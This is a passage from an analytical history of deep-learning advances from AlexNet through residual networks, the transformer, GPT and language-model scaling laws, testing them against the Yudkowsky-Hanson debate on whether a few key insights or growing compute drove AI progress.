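Krizhevsky's team published its GPU code, and the next ImageNet contest, in 2013, drew 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the vast majority of the 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks. Eighteen teams entered the classification task, and nine beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4 percent, which it had achieved without outside images. The University of Amsterdam cut its error rate from 29.6 to 14.3 percent in one year, and Oxford cut its rate from 27.0 to 15.2 percent. The winner, the company Clarifai, reached 11.7 percent by averaging the predictions of several large networks.

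AlexNet's advantage lasted about a year. In the 2014 ImageNet competition, almost all of the 36 teams used convolutional networks. Google's GoogLeNet won with an error rate of 6.7 percent. Oxford's VGG, a simpler design with up to 19 layers, came second with 7.3 percent.

### Graphics cards or better designs

According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the most important thing about AlexNet was that its makers wrote it to run on GPUs, which let them train a far bigger network in about a week. No particular algorithm mattered as much. If so, AlexNet is a good example of the pattern Hanson described in 2011, in which an old method is run on cheaper hardware.

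The timings partly support this reading. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, estimates that the training took 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP. It puts the peak speed of each graphics card at about 1.6 trillion operations per second, against 0.2 trillion for an ordinary processor of the time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two cards, which implies that the cards ran at roughly 40 percent of their peak speed. At the same fraction of its own peak, the ordinary processor would have needed about three months. A team could have waited that long for one run, but Krizhevsky's team had to compare many versions of the network.

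Graphics cards alone were not enough, though. The Amsterdam team had already used one in 2011 to train a classifier on hand-designed features for the contest's object-location task. The team's error in naming objects that year was 31.0 percent. The hardware made such a difference in 2012 because Krizhevsky's team had a method that kept getting more accurate with more computation.

A second objection comes from what happened after 2012. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, examined how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet. They trained published architectures on ImageNet, stopped each one when it reached AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent, and counted the operations used.

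| Architecture | Efficiency relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, first version (2017) | 21 |
| ShuffleNet, second version (2018) | 25 |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 44 |

The compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown estimate that hardware became 11 times more efficient over the same period. GoogLeNet needed less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy because it took only one eleventh as many passes through the images, though each pass required 2.6 times as much calculation. Some successful designs saved no compute. A version of VGG, for example, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but took more compute to reach any given level of accuracy.

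The figure of 44 depends on several choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if Krizhevsky's team had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown made the newer networks' learning rate (the size of each training step) fall smoothly rather than in sudden drops, which alone often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. But they did little else to tune the newer designs for this target, so 44 is probably too low.

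A 44-fold saving cuts the estimated three months to about two days, the time an ordinary processor of 2012 would have needed to match AlexNet with the best design of 2019. The figure is rough because real speed also depends on how well a design suits the chip. Even so, it shows that the graphics cards were necessary only because better designs were missing, and a believer in the insight model could reasonably point to this. But the better designs came from many people over seven years, and none of the five steps in the table is larger than 4.3-fold. Finding EfficientNet's design also took heavy computing, because it relied on a program that trained and compared many candidate architectures.

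Hernandez and Brown suspected that the savings came from several sources, including sparser connections, residual connections, automated architecture search, and better matching of a network's size to its task. Another was batch normalization, a 2015 method that rescales each unit's values during training to keep them in a standard range. They had run only a few ablations, and they warned that the designers whose papers they relied on had reasons to emphasize what was new. Their measurement starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet saved over earlier methods. They thought this saving was large but did not try to estimate it.

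Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical formula to data from 124 published ImageNet models instead of training new ones. The formula predicts accuracy from compute, number of training images and year of publication. They measure algorithmic improvement by the effect of the year with the other two held fixed. They estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from four to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well inside that interval.

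Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from the choice of target. Early designs can reach an easy target with more compute, so later ideas seem to save little. On a hard target, the early designs may need impossible amounts of compute, so the same ideas seem to save a great deal. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60 percent, but every 0.7 months for 88 percent. Hernandez and Brown's target, AlexNet's accuracy, is at the easy end.

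Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit for particular improvements. Each factor's apparent contribution depends on the order in which the factors are upgraded, so they averaged over every order. They attributed 65 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to a 50-layer residual network to algorithms and 35 percent to compute. For the improvement from AlexNet to one of the largest image models of 2022, they attributed 42 percent to algorithms, 44 percent to compute and 15 percent to data. The 65 percent figure is the best numerical support for the insight model in these years. But their method counts everything that improved over time apart from compute and data as algorithms, including better software libraries, and it does not show whether the progress came from one large idea or many small ones.

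Andrej Karpathy ran two experiments with LeCun's network from 1989. By adding modern techniques such as dropout and rectified linear units, he cut its test error by more than half without using more data or compute. But when he replaced the network with a tiny version of a modern transformer that used as much compute as the original, it performed poorly. So some later ideas would have helped immediately in 1989, while others are useful only with large computers.

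### Why deeper networks got worse

By 2014 the leading networks had about 20 layers, and adding more stopped improving results. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared plain networks, which simply stack one layer on another, at different depths. On a small image dataset, a 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one.

Puzzlingly, the deeper network also did worse on its training images. An overfitted network does well on those and badly on new ones, so overfitting wasn't the cause. In principle, a deeper network can always match a shallower one. If its first layers copy the shallower network's weights and each extra layer passes its input through unchanged, the two networks give identical answers. Good weights for the deeper network therefore existed, but training didn't find them, even when it ran three times as long.

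He's team, four researchers at Microsoft, concluded that a stack of ordinary layers has trouble learning to leave its input alone. Their remedy was to make that the starting point. They grouped the layers into blocks of two or three and added each block's input to its output:

y = x + F(x)

Here x is the input to the block, F(x) is what its layers compute, and y is the output passed to the next block. If a block works best by passing its input through unchanged, training only has to push its weights toward zero. Otherwise, the layers learn the difference between the input and the desired output, called the residual. Adding x to F(x) requires no extra weights and almost no extra calculation.

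The addition also changes the backward pass. The slope of a plain block is F′(x), and gradients vanish when many such slopes in a row are small. The slope of a residual block is 1 + F′(x). If F′(x) is 0.2 in each of ten blocks, the plain chain multiplies the signal by about one ten-millionth and the residual chain multiplies it by about six. For two blocks with F′(x) equal to a and b, the product (1 + a)(1 + b) equals 1 + a + b + ab. The 1 is the part of the signal that bypasses both blocks undiminished. If a and b are negative, the other terms can cancel some of it. With ten values of −0.2, the signal still falls to about a tenth, which is enough to learn from.

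He and colleagues did not think vanishing gradients were what made deep plain networks hard to train, although residual networks are usually said to work by preventing them. Their plain networks already used batch normalization, and they checked that the gradients were of a healthy size. They guessed that deep plain networks improve extremely slowly for some other reason, and left the question for later. They argued that residual networks are easier to train because a small correction is easier to learn than a whole transformation. As evidence, they found that layers generally gave weaker responses in residual networks than in plain ones, and weaker still in deeper residual networks.

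The main comparison used ImageNet and networks with equal numbers of weights. The figures are top-1 errors.

| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the addition made training faster but hardly changed the final error. At 34 layers, it cut the error by 3.5 points, and the deeper network now did better than the shallower one. The team then used slightly different blocks to build networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers, and the error fell with each increase in depth, to 21.43 percent. The 152-layer network took 11.3 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, three times as many as the 34-layer one but fewer than VGG. Training it took up to 10^19 FLOP, about 16 times the textbook's estimate for AlexNet by the same counting method.

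Adding layers eventually stopped helping. On the small dataset, the team trained a 1,202-layer network to a training error below 0.1 percent, but it did worse on new images than a 110-layer network. They attributed this to overfitting, which more training data would reduce.

A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 percent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, says it was the first to beat a trained human, who gets about 5 percent wrong. The residual network paper, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, lists two earlier combinations of networks with errors of 4.94 and 4.82 percent, the second of which used batch normalization. So about three fifths of the improvement from GoogLeNet's 6.7 percent to 3.57 percent came before residual networks.

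### Highway networks

Seven months before He's team published, three researchers in Switzerland had described a very similar fix. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, gave each layer a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the layer's input:

y = T × H(x) + (1 − T) × x

H(x) is the ordinary output of the layer and T is the gate. When T is close to 0, the layer copies its input and its slope is close to 1. When T is close to 1, it acts like a plain layer. The idea came from long short-term memory, a type of network for sequences that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber invented in the 1990s, which uses gates to carry information across many steps. Training started with the gates nearly closed, so at first the whole network came close to copying its input.

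Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber tested plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on handwritten digits. The plain networks got much harder to train as depth increased, while a 100-layer highway network trained as well as a 10-layer plain one. In July 2015 they published a fuller paper, *Training Very Deep Networks*, in which they reported training networks with hundreds of layers directly.

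Kaiming He's team cited both papers, called the work concurrent, and pointed out two differences. A highway gate can close off the copied input, whereas a residual block always adds it. And nobody had shown that highway networks became more accurate beyond 100 layers. On the small image dataset, a 32-layer residual network had a test error of 7.51 percent, compared with 7.54 percent for the best highway network, which had five times as many weights. A 110-layer residual network reached 6.43 percent. *Highway Networks* has no ImageNet results.

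The two formulas are closer than this contrast suggests. Srivastava and his colleagues first wrote their layer with two independent gates, one for H(x) and one for x. Setting both to 1 gives H(x) + x, which is a residual block. They then required the gates to add up to 1, "for simplicity", which ruled out the residual block that He's team made famous. He's team contributed the simpler form and showed on a hard task that it makes much deeper networks worth having.

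Later networks kept residual connections, which add the input of a layer or block of layers to its output. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use them, as did AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself Go. The transformer has them around each of its layers, so the language models built on it have them too. Models with published designs commonly normalize the values that enter each block's layers and leave the values carried by the residual connections unchanged. Companies keep the full designs of many of the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 secret, so outsiders can't confirm that all of them still do this.

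### AlexNet and residual networks against the six tests

Dropout, batch normalization and residual connections bring the number of large ideas since backpropagation to about eight, which still fits Yudkowsky's guess of about ten insights. But much of the progress after AlexNet came in smaller steps. Most of the parts of AlexNet that were measured separately added one or two points each, and no single design accounts for the 44-fold saving.

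Residual networks are the best example so far of a simple insight, because the whole idea is one addition. AlexNet is harder to count as an idea. Each of its parts can be explained in a paragraph, but the achievement was making them all work together at a new scale, which took much careful programming.

AlexNet had three authors and residual networks had four, so both meet the "small group" criterion. Andrew Howard fits it even better, since he entered the 2013 ImageNet contest alone and got an error rate of 13.6 percent. In 2014 he got 8.1 percent, the same as the four Microsoft researchers who would publish residual networks a year later. But all of them depended on a dataset that a crowd of paid workers had labeled, and AlexNet could not have won without it.

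AlexNet and residual networks differ most in whether they supplied a missing piece. Almost all the ideas in AlexNet were already in the literature in 2012, and the recent changes were in data and hardware. Schmidhuber's laboratory was already winning smaller contests with similar networks, so somebody else would probably have produced a comparable result within a year or two. AlexNet is therefore evidence against the view that ideas were the bottleneck.

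Residual networks count in favor of the view that deep learning's advances were the key insights classical AI-risk writers expected. Plain and residual networks of 34 layers took the same compute to train, and training the plain one for longer did not fix its problem, so the field lacked an idea. The problem was new, because few people had the compute to train 30 layers on ImageNet much before 2014, and two groups had published solutions by the end of 2015. Others would soon have found the idea too, although Yudkowsky's view never required that others be slow to find a key insight.

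Neither team gained a "lead" from its method, because both published. The AlexNet team also released its code, and a year later half the field had passed its result. Kaiming He's team published the formula, layer sizes and training settings in the same year that it won. The addition in a residual block works in almost any network, including ones for Go and for language. This counts against Yudkowsky's claims about secrecy and incompatible designs.

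Neither AlexNet nor residual networks meet the "explanatory" criterion. Krizhevsky's team showed that removing any one of AlexNet's middle layers made it perform worse, but had no theory of why depth matters. Kaiming He's team could not explain why deep networks without residual connections train so badly, and their paper contains no account of what intelligence is.

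## The transformer, 2017

The networks in the ImageNet contest took in a whole picture at once. Text comes as a sequence of varying length, and until 2017 most researchers used networks that processed it one word at a time. The transformer, which eight researchers at Google designed for machine translation, processes all the words in a sentence together.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network carries a hidden state, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, from one word to the next. At word number t, it computes a new state from the word, x_t, and the previous state:

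h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

The function f uses the same weights at every step, so the network can handle a sentence of any length. But anything the network retains about the start of the sentence has to stay in the state until the end.

A backward pass through 50 words multiplies 50 slopes, so the gradient can vanish as it does in a 50-layer network. Long short-term memory (LSTM), the 1997 design whose gates later inspired highway networks, eased this problem and became the standard network for language. Google's 2016 translation system had eight LSTM layers for the source sentence and eight for the translation.

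A network with gates still had to process words in order, so a computer couldn't start on word 50 until it had finished word 49. A graphics card is fast only when it has thousands of calculations to do at once. It can work on many sentences side by side, but its memory limits how many. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) reports that a basic version of Google's system took six days to train on 96 graphics cards. More hardware did help. In 2018, one team used 128 newer cards to train a large relative of the LSTM on 40 gigabytes of product reviews, going through them three times in four hours. An earlier team had needed a month to go through them once.

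### How attention works

The first neural translation systems had two parts. An encoder compressed the source sentence into a single list of numbers, and a decoder produced the translation from that list. The list had the same length for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suggested that this fixed length was holding the systems back. Their system kept the encoder's state at every source word. For each word of the translation, the decoder took a weighted average of these states, with the largest weights on the most relevant source words. This mechanism is called attention, and the network learned how to set the weights through backpropagation.

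Researchers score translations with BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. When Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks on English and French sentences of up to 50 words, adding attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. Without attention, the score fell sharply as sentences got longer, but with it the score held steady even beyond 50 words. The best conventional system still scored higher, at 33.30.

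Their network was still recurrent. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and let attention do its work. In self-attention, each word takes a weighted average over the words of its own sentence. The network multiplies the vector for each word (its list of numbers) by three tables of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help to interpret the word, the key describes what information the word offers, and the value is that information. The formula is:

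Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, one row per word, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ scores every query against every key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

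Take the words "the river bank", where "bank" could mean the edge of a river or a place that keeps money. Suppose d is 2, the query for "bank" is (2, 0), and the two numbers in each value stand for water and money.

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.768 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.187 | (2, 2) |

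The score for "river" is 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4. Raising e to the powers 0, 2.83 and 1.41 gives 1, 16.9 and 4.1, which add up to 22.0, so the weight on "river" is 16.9/22.0 = 0.768. The new vector for "bank" has 0.768 × 4 + 0.187 × 2 = 3.45 for water and 0.187 × 2 = 0.37 for money. The word's own value was split evenly between the two meanings, but the new vector is mostly water. The numbers in a trained network rarely have such clear meanings.

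The computer works out new vectors for "the" and "river" at the same time, because none of the three results depends on another. Any two words are also a single step apart, whereas a recurrent network has to carry a signal through every word between them. However, the number of scores grows with the square of the number of words, so three words need nine scores and a thousand words need a million. Self-attention still took less calculation than a recurrent layer for the sentences in translation tests, because it does so whenever a sentence has fewer words than each word's vector has numbers, and the transformer's vectors had 512.

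Dividing the scores by √d keeps gradients from vanishing. The keys had 64 entries, and if the entries of queries and keys vary independently with a typical size of 1, their scores have a typical size of 8. Two scores that differ by 8 get weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. Softmax is then nearly flat, like the ends of a sigmoid, and almost no gradient gets through. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the scores back to a typical size of 1.

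Each layer of the transformer has eight of these attention operations, or heads, side by side. Separate heads can track different relationships between words, which a single weighted average would blend together. In the trained network, two heads apparently linked the word "its" to what it referred to.

Attention also ignores word order, so it would process "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically. The designers therefore gave each position its own pattern of numbers, computed from sine and cosine waves of many lengths, and added that pattern to the vector of the word in that position.

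Much of the rest came from earlier work. After each attention layer, a small network with rectified linear units processes each word's vector separately. A residual connection, which the designers credited to He's team, adds the input of each attention layer and each small network to its output. The model then rescales the sum by layer normalization, a method from 2016. The encoder and the decoder each have six layers built from these parts, and the decoder's layers also attend to the encoder's output. A mask in the decoder gives later words an attention weight of zero, so during training the model can predict every word of a translation at once without using the words it is meant to predict.

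### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained two versions on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics cards. The base model, with 65 million weights, took 12 hours, and the big model, with 213 million, took three and a half days. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from English and training compute in FLOP. An ensemble combines several trained networks.

| System | German | French | Compute, German | Compute, French |
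|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Facebook's convolutional system | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Google's mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Facebook's system, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

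On German, the base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the compute of the rival in the table that used the least. On French, it did worse than all the rivals in the table, but it used only about a fortieth of the compute of the three single systems and less than a three-hundredth of that of Facebook's ensemble. The big model's French score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and table but 41.0 in the results discussion. Either score beats every earlier single network, but 41.0 would fall slightly short of Facebook's ensemble.

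The team estimated compute by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each GPU model. If a recurrent network left a GPU half idle, the estimate still counted the idle half. Some of the transformer's saving in compute may therefore come from keeping the GPUs busy rather than from doing less arithmetic. The systems also differed in many ways besides architecture, including vocabulary and training method.

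The team's ablations changed one thing at a time in the base model and measured translation into German on a separate set of sentences.

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Base model | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| Learned position vectors instead of waves | 25.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
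| Training toward full certainty instead of 90 percent | 25.3 |
| Big model | 26.4 |

Among the variants that "Attention Is All You Need" reports, removing layers hurt performance most, and removing dropout, a method from 2012, hurt it more than using a single attention head. None of the variants removes self-attention, the residual connections or all information about position. These results therefore show how sensitive the design is to its settings, but they can't show how much replacing recurrence helped.

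### Eight authors and a large company

A note on the paper's first page describes the eight contributions as equal and the order of names as random. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, an idea he had started developing around 2014. In 2016 he and three colleagues published a paper that tried self-attention on short texts. The colleagues then turned to using the results in Google's products. Uszkoreit recruited Illia Polosukhin, who worked on answering search questions, over lunch, and Ashish Vaswani joined from the building next door. Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first transformers. Niki Parmar tuned and tested many variants, and Llion Jones was responsible for the first codebase. Łukasz Kaiser and his intern Aidan Gomez, an undergraduate, spent much of their time on Tensor2Tensor, a software library that replaced that codebase and greatly sped up the work.

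In interviews years later, Uszkoreit said that the early model had been no better than an LSTM. Then Noam Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, overheard some of the team talking in a corridor. He joined, wrote his own version of the code, and contributed the scaling by √d, the multiple heads and the sinusoidal position encodings, and the results improved sharply. Uszkoreit said that ideas like self-attention need very careful implementation, often by a few experienced "magicians", "to even show any signs of life." Gomez recalled weeks of rapid trial and error in which the team added and removed every possible combination of parts.

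This history doesn't fully fit either side of the old debate. A few people had a deep idea and made it work, but the central idea was about three years old and had not yet beaten the LSTM. The final gain came from a series of smaller choices, which is closer to what Hanson described.

Google's software and staff were harder to match than its machines. Many university departments could have used eight graphics cards for 12 hours, although the 18 variants in the full ablation table would have taken about nine days on the same machine, and the team tried many more. *Learning Accurate Integer Transformer Machine-Translation Models* (2020) lists 13 authors for the 2018 paper on Google's Tensor2Tensor software, six of whom were not among the transformer's eight. Two of those six, Nal Kalchbrenner and Stephan Gouws, had commented on the transformer paper, and Kalchbrenner was the lead author of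 an earlier convolutional translation network.

In one respect, the eight researchers closely fit the small team that Yudkowsky predicted. He wanted good researchers whom nobody pestered for progress reports, and Google's executives saw the transformer as one more interesting project and seldom asked about it. His 2013 scenario also names Google as a possible home for the decisive project. But the eight were not trying to build general AI, though Vaswani did suspect that the design would be useful beyond translation. They also found one another because a large company had put dozens of specialists in neighboring buildings. An isolated team would not have had Shazeer walking down its corridor. The eight were a small group, but they are poor evidence that such a group could have done the work alone.

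### How close others were

Facebook's convolutional system appeared in May 2017, a month before the transformer. Gehring and colleagues had also dropped recurrence so that the network could process all the words of a sentence in parallel during training. Their system had residual connections, position vectors and a dot-product attention step in every decoder layer. It used attention to connect the translation to the source sentence but relied on convolution to connect words within each sentence, and the decoder could reach back only about 25 words. The German version took 18.5 days to train on one graphics card, and the French version took about 37 days on eight.

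Facebook's team was therefore one substitution away from the transformer. It already used attention between two sentences and needed only to use it within each sentence as well. Other groups had done that for reading comprehension and summarization, though nearly always alongside a recurrent network. The essay *you could have invented transformers* builds up to the design by fixing the weaknesses of earlier language models one at a time. It makes the path look natural, as such reconstructions usually do when the writer already knows the result.

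At the time, many experts thought the last step was a mistake. Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist, was doubtful, and a Google colleague told Jones that it might not work. Gehring's team found that attention took too little time to be the bottleneck in translation, but they still kept convolution. Someone else would probably have published a network much like the transformer within a year or two, though it might have taken longer if the first attempts had done no better than Uszkoreit's.

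### From Google to OpenAI

Google filed provisional patents, a routine defensive step, and let the team publish everything. The paper appeared in June 2017, and the code was on a public website. At the conference that December, the authors talked to a crowd for four hours until security sent everyone away. Hochreiter, whose LSTM the transformer was about to displace, came by to praise the work.

Google started using transformers in its products in 2018, beginning with translation. Around the time the paper came out, Shazeer had proposed that Google abandon its search index and train one huge transformer instead. Even Kaiser thought this was ridiculous at the time.

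OpenAI moved faster. Sutskever, who had co-created AlexNet and was by then OpenAI's chief researcher, knew the transformer team from his years at Google and suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work on the idea. In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan, Sutskever and a fourth colleague presented the first GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*.

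GPT keeps only the decoder half of the transformer. Radford and colleagues took this simplification from a later Google paper by Kaiser, Shazeer and others. They first trained a 12-layer network to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. Then they fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on labeled examples of particular tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best earlier results on nine of 12 datasets. OpenAI said the first stage, called pre-training, took one month on eight graphics cards, which it described as expensive.

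The team also measured how much the architecture and the pre-training each contributed, using the average score on a set of language tasks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Transformer with pre-training | 74.7 |
| LSTM with pre-training | 69.1 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 59.9 |

Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the score by 5.6 points, while skipping the pre-training lowered it by 14.8. The LSTM had only one layer, so a deeper one might have narrowed the gap. On these tasks at least, learning from a large amount of raw text helped more than the new architecture, and other researchers had already pre-trained LSTMs in the same way.

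Radford and colleagues suspected that a network learns to do many tasks because doing them helps it predict text. They tested this on the network before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, for example, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the network gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Scores on several such tests rose steadily during pre-training, and the LSTM's scores were more erratic than the transformer's.

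### Rival designs at matched compute

If some other architecture can do as well with the same compute, the field needed something like the transformer but not this particular design. Gomez, one of its inventors, hopes for a replacement. "I think the world needs something better than the transformer," he said at a panel with several of his co-authors, according to Nvidia.

The transformer's main rivals avoid comparing every word with every other. State-space models carry a state of fixed size from word to word, as recurrent networks do, but can be trained in parallel. Hybrids mix these layers with attention layers. Researchers have trained such models with billions of weights. But as of October 2025, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* that they knew of no systematic comparison between transformers and models whose computation grows only in proportion to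 the length of the text.

They supplied one for the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose main layers can process a whole text in parallel during training. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion weights, on the same collection of web pages. They used compute budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP and measured how well each model predicted unseen text. At every budget they compared, the best xLSTM had a lower error than the best transformer.

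Beck and colleagues attribute the xLSTM's advantage to its needing less computation to combine information across words, which allows a larger network on the same compute budget. When they gave each architecture its best size for a given budget, the results for both fell close to a single line relating error to the number of weights, so a transformer and an xLSTM of equal size did about equally well. The xLSTM's advantage should grow with longer texts, because the computation needed for attention rises with the square of the length.

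The team had a stake in the outcome, since it included Hochreiter, the LSTM's co-inventor, and several people who work for NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM. They based the training settings for both architectures on an xLSTM recipe, and their transformer used the design of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. Their largest training run used far less compute than a frontier model's. Predicting web text well also doesn't guarantee equal ability on harder tasks, such as finding one detail in a long document, where a fixed-size state may be a handicap. An independent team with a more recent transformer could well find a smaller gap or none.

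But even a tie would mean that a descendant of the recurrent network can keep up with the transformer once it trains in parallel. This is compatible with the finding that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with compute, because the xLSTM lacks the LSTM's main handicap. The xLSTM also has the transformer's general layout, in which layers that combine information across words alternate with layers that process each word separately. So the result suggests that the field needed parallel training and a good way to move information across a text, and that self-attention was one of several ways to get them.

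### The transformer against the six tests

Attention, the removal of recurrence and pre-training on raw text bring the number of large ideas since backpropagation to about eleven. On the "few" test, this still fits Yudkowsky's guess of about ten, but the total depends on how large an idea must be to count. The transformer also relied on layer normalization, a recent training algorithm called Adam and a method for splitting rare words into pieces, and including ideas of that size would soon bring the total above twenty.

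The attention formula is "simple", since it fits on one line. The full network takes several pages to describe, and the first attempts to build it did not improve on the LSTM. The transformer paper had eight authors and the GPT paper had four, so both meet the "small group" criterion, but both teams worked with a company's machines, software and colleagues.

As a "missing piece", the transformer falls between AlexNet and residual networks. It beat the best earlier machine translations into German with less compute than its rivals had used, which shows that the field had lacked an idea rather than hardware. But Facebook had most of the same design a month earlier, and the xLSTM results suggest that a different idea could have worked too.

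The transformer fails the "lead" test more clearly than any other advance. Google had the design first, employed all but one of its inventors when the paper came out, and owned far more computers than OpenAI, yet OpenAI built the first GPT. The idea reached OpenAI through publication and people changing employers, the routes Hanson had named in 2011. All eight authors have since left Google, most of them to found companies.

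The transformer didn't come with an explanation of intelligence either. "Attention Is All You Need" justified self-attention by the amount of computation it needs per layer, its suitability for parallel hardware and the short path between distant words, which are reasons to expect a network to train well. The closest anyone came to a claim about intelligence in this work was the GPT team's hypothesis that predicting text forces a network to learn other tasks.

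## The view that ideas mattered only through scale, 2018 to 2022

The first GPT gained more from pre-training on thousands of books than from the transformer's design. Over the next few years, several researchers concluded more generally that a good design matters mainly because it lets a network use more compute and data. If they were right, even a real discovery such as residual connections supports the insight model less than it seems to.

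### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation work best in the long run, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who assume that computers will stay the same see building in human knowledge as the only way to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available in little more time than a typical project takes, and programs full of human knowledge are often badly suited to using it.

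Sutton draws his examples from four fields. Most chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers gave up hand-designed features for networks with little built in beyond convolution.

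Sutton's argument left room for ideas such as search, self-play and convolution. He objected to building people's own discoveries about chess or speech into a program. He thought the contents of minds were "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so programmers should supply only the general methods that can find those contents. This counts against Hanson's early hopes for hand-typed knowledge at least as much as against Yudkowsky's suspicion that learning was one master trick.

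Sutton and Yudkowsky disagree more clearly about hardware. Yudkowsky used computer chess to show that a better program is worth more than a faster machine, while Sutton used it to show that heavy computation beats human expertise. Both can be right, because programmers can keep improving a program whose basic method depends on heavy computation. Sutton's two-page essay contains no measurements. He also chose fields in which computation won, and didn't look for general methods that failed despite plenty of computation.

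### The scaling law for language models

The measurements came ten months later. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 2.30 if p were always 10 percent, and 1.61 if p were always 20 percent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured the loss on pages they had held back. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, which researchers usually call parameters, and the datasets had between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss closely followed a simple formula:

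L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

N is the number of weights, excluding those that turn tokens and their positions into vectors. N_c is a fitted constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, with no deeper meaning. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 1.60 for one with 175 billion. So making the model 117 times larger roughly doubles the typical probability of the right token, from 10 to 20 percent. The larger model is far beyond the sizes that Kaplan's team tested.

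Because the exponent is small, doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by only 5 percent, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. The team fitted similar formulas for data and compute. Ten times as much compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11 percent. People were impressed by how predictable these returns were, with no sign of the trend bending across a millionfold range of model sizes. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why the formulas worked. They also knew the trends had to end, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and guessed that this would happen by about a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

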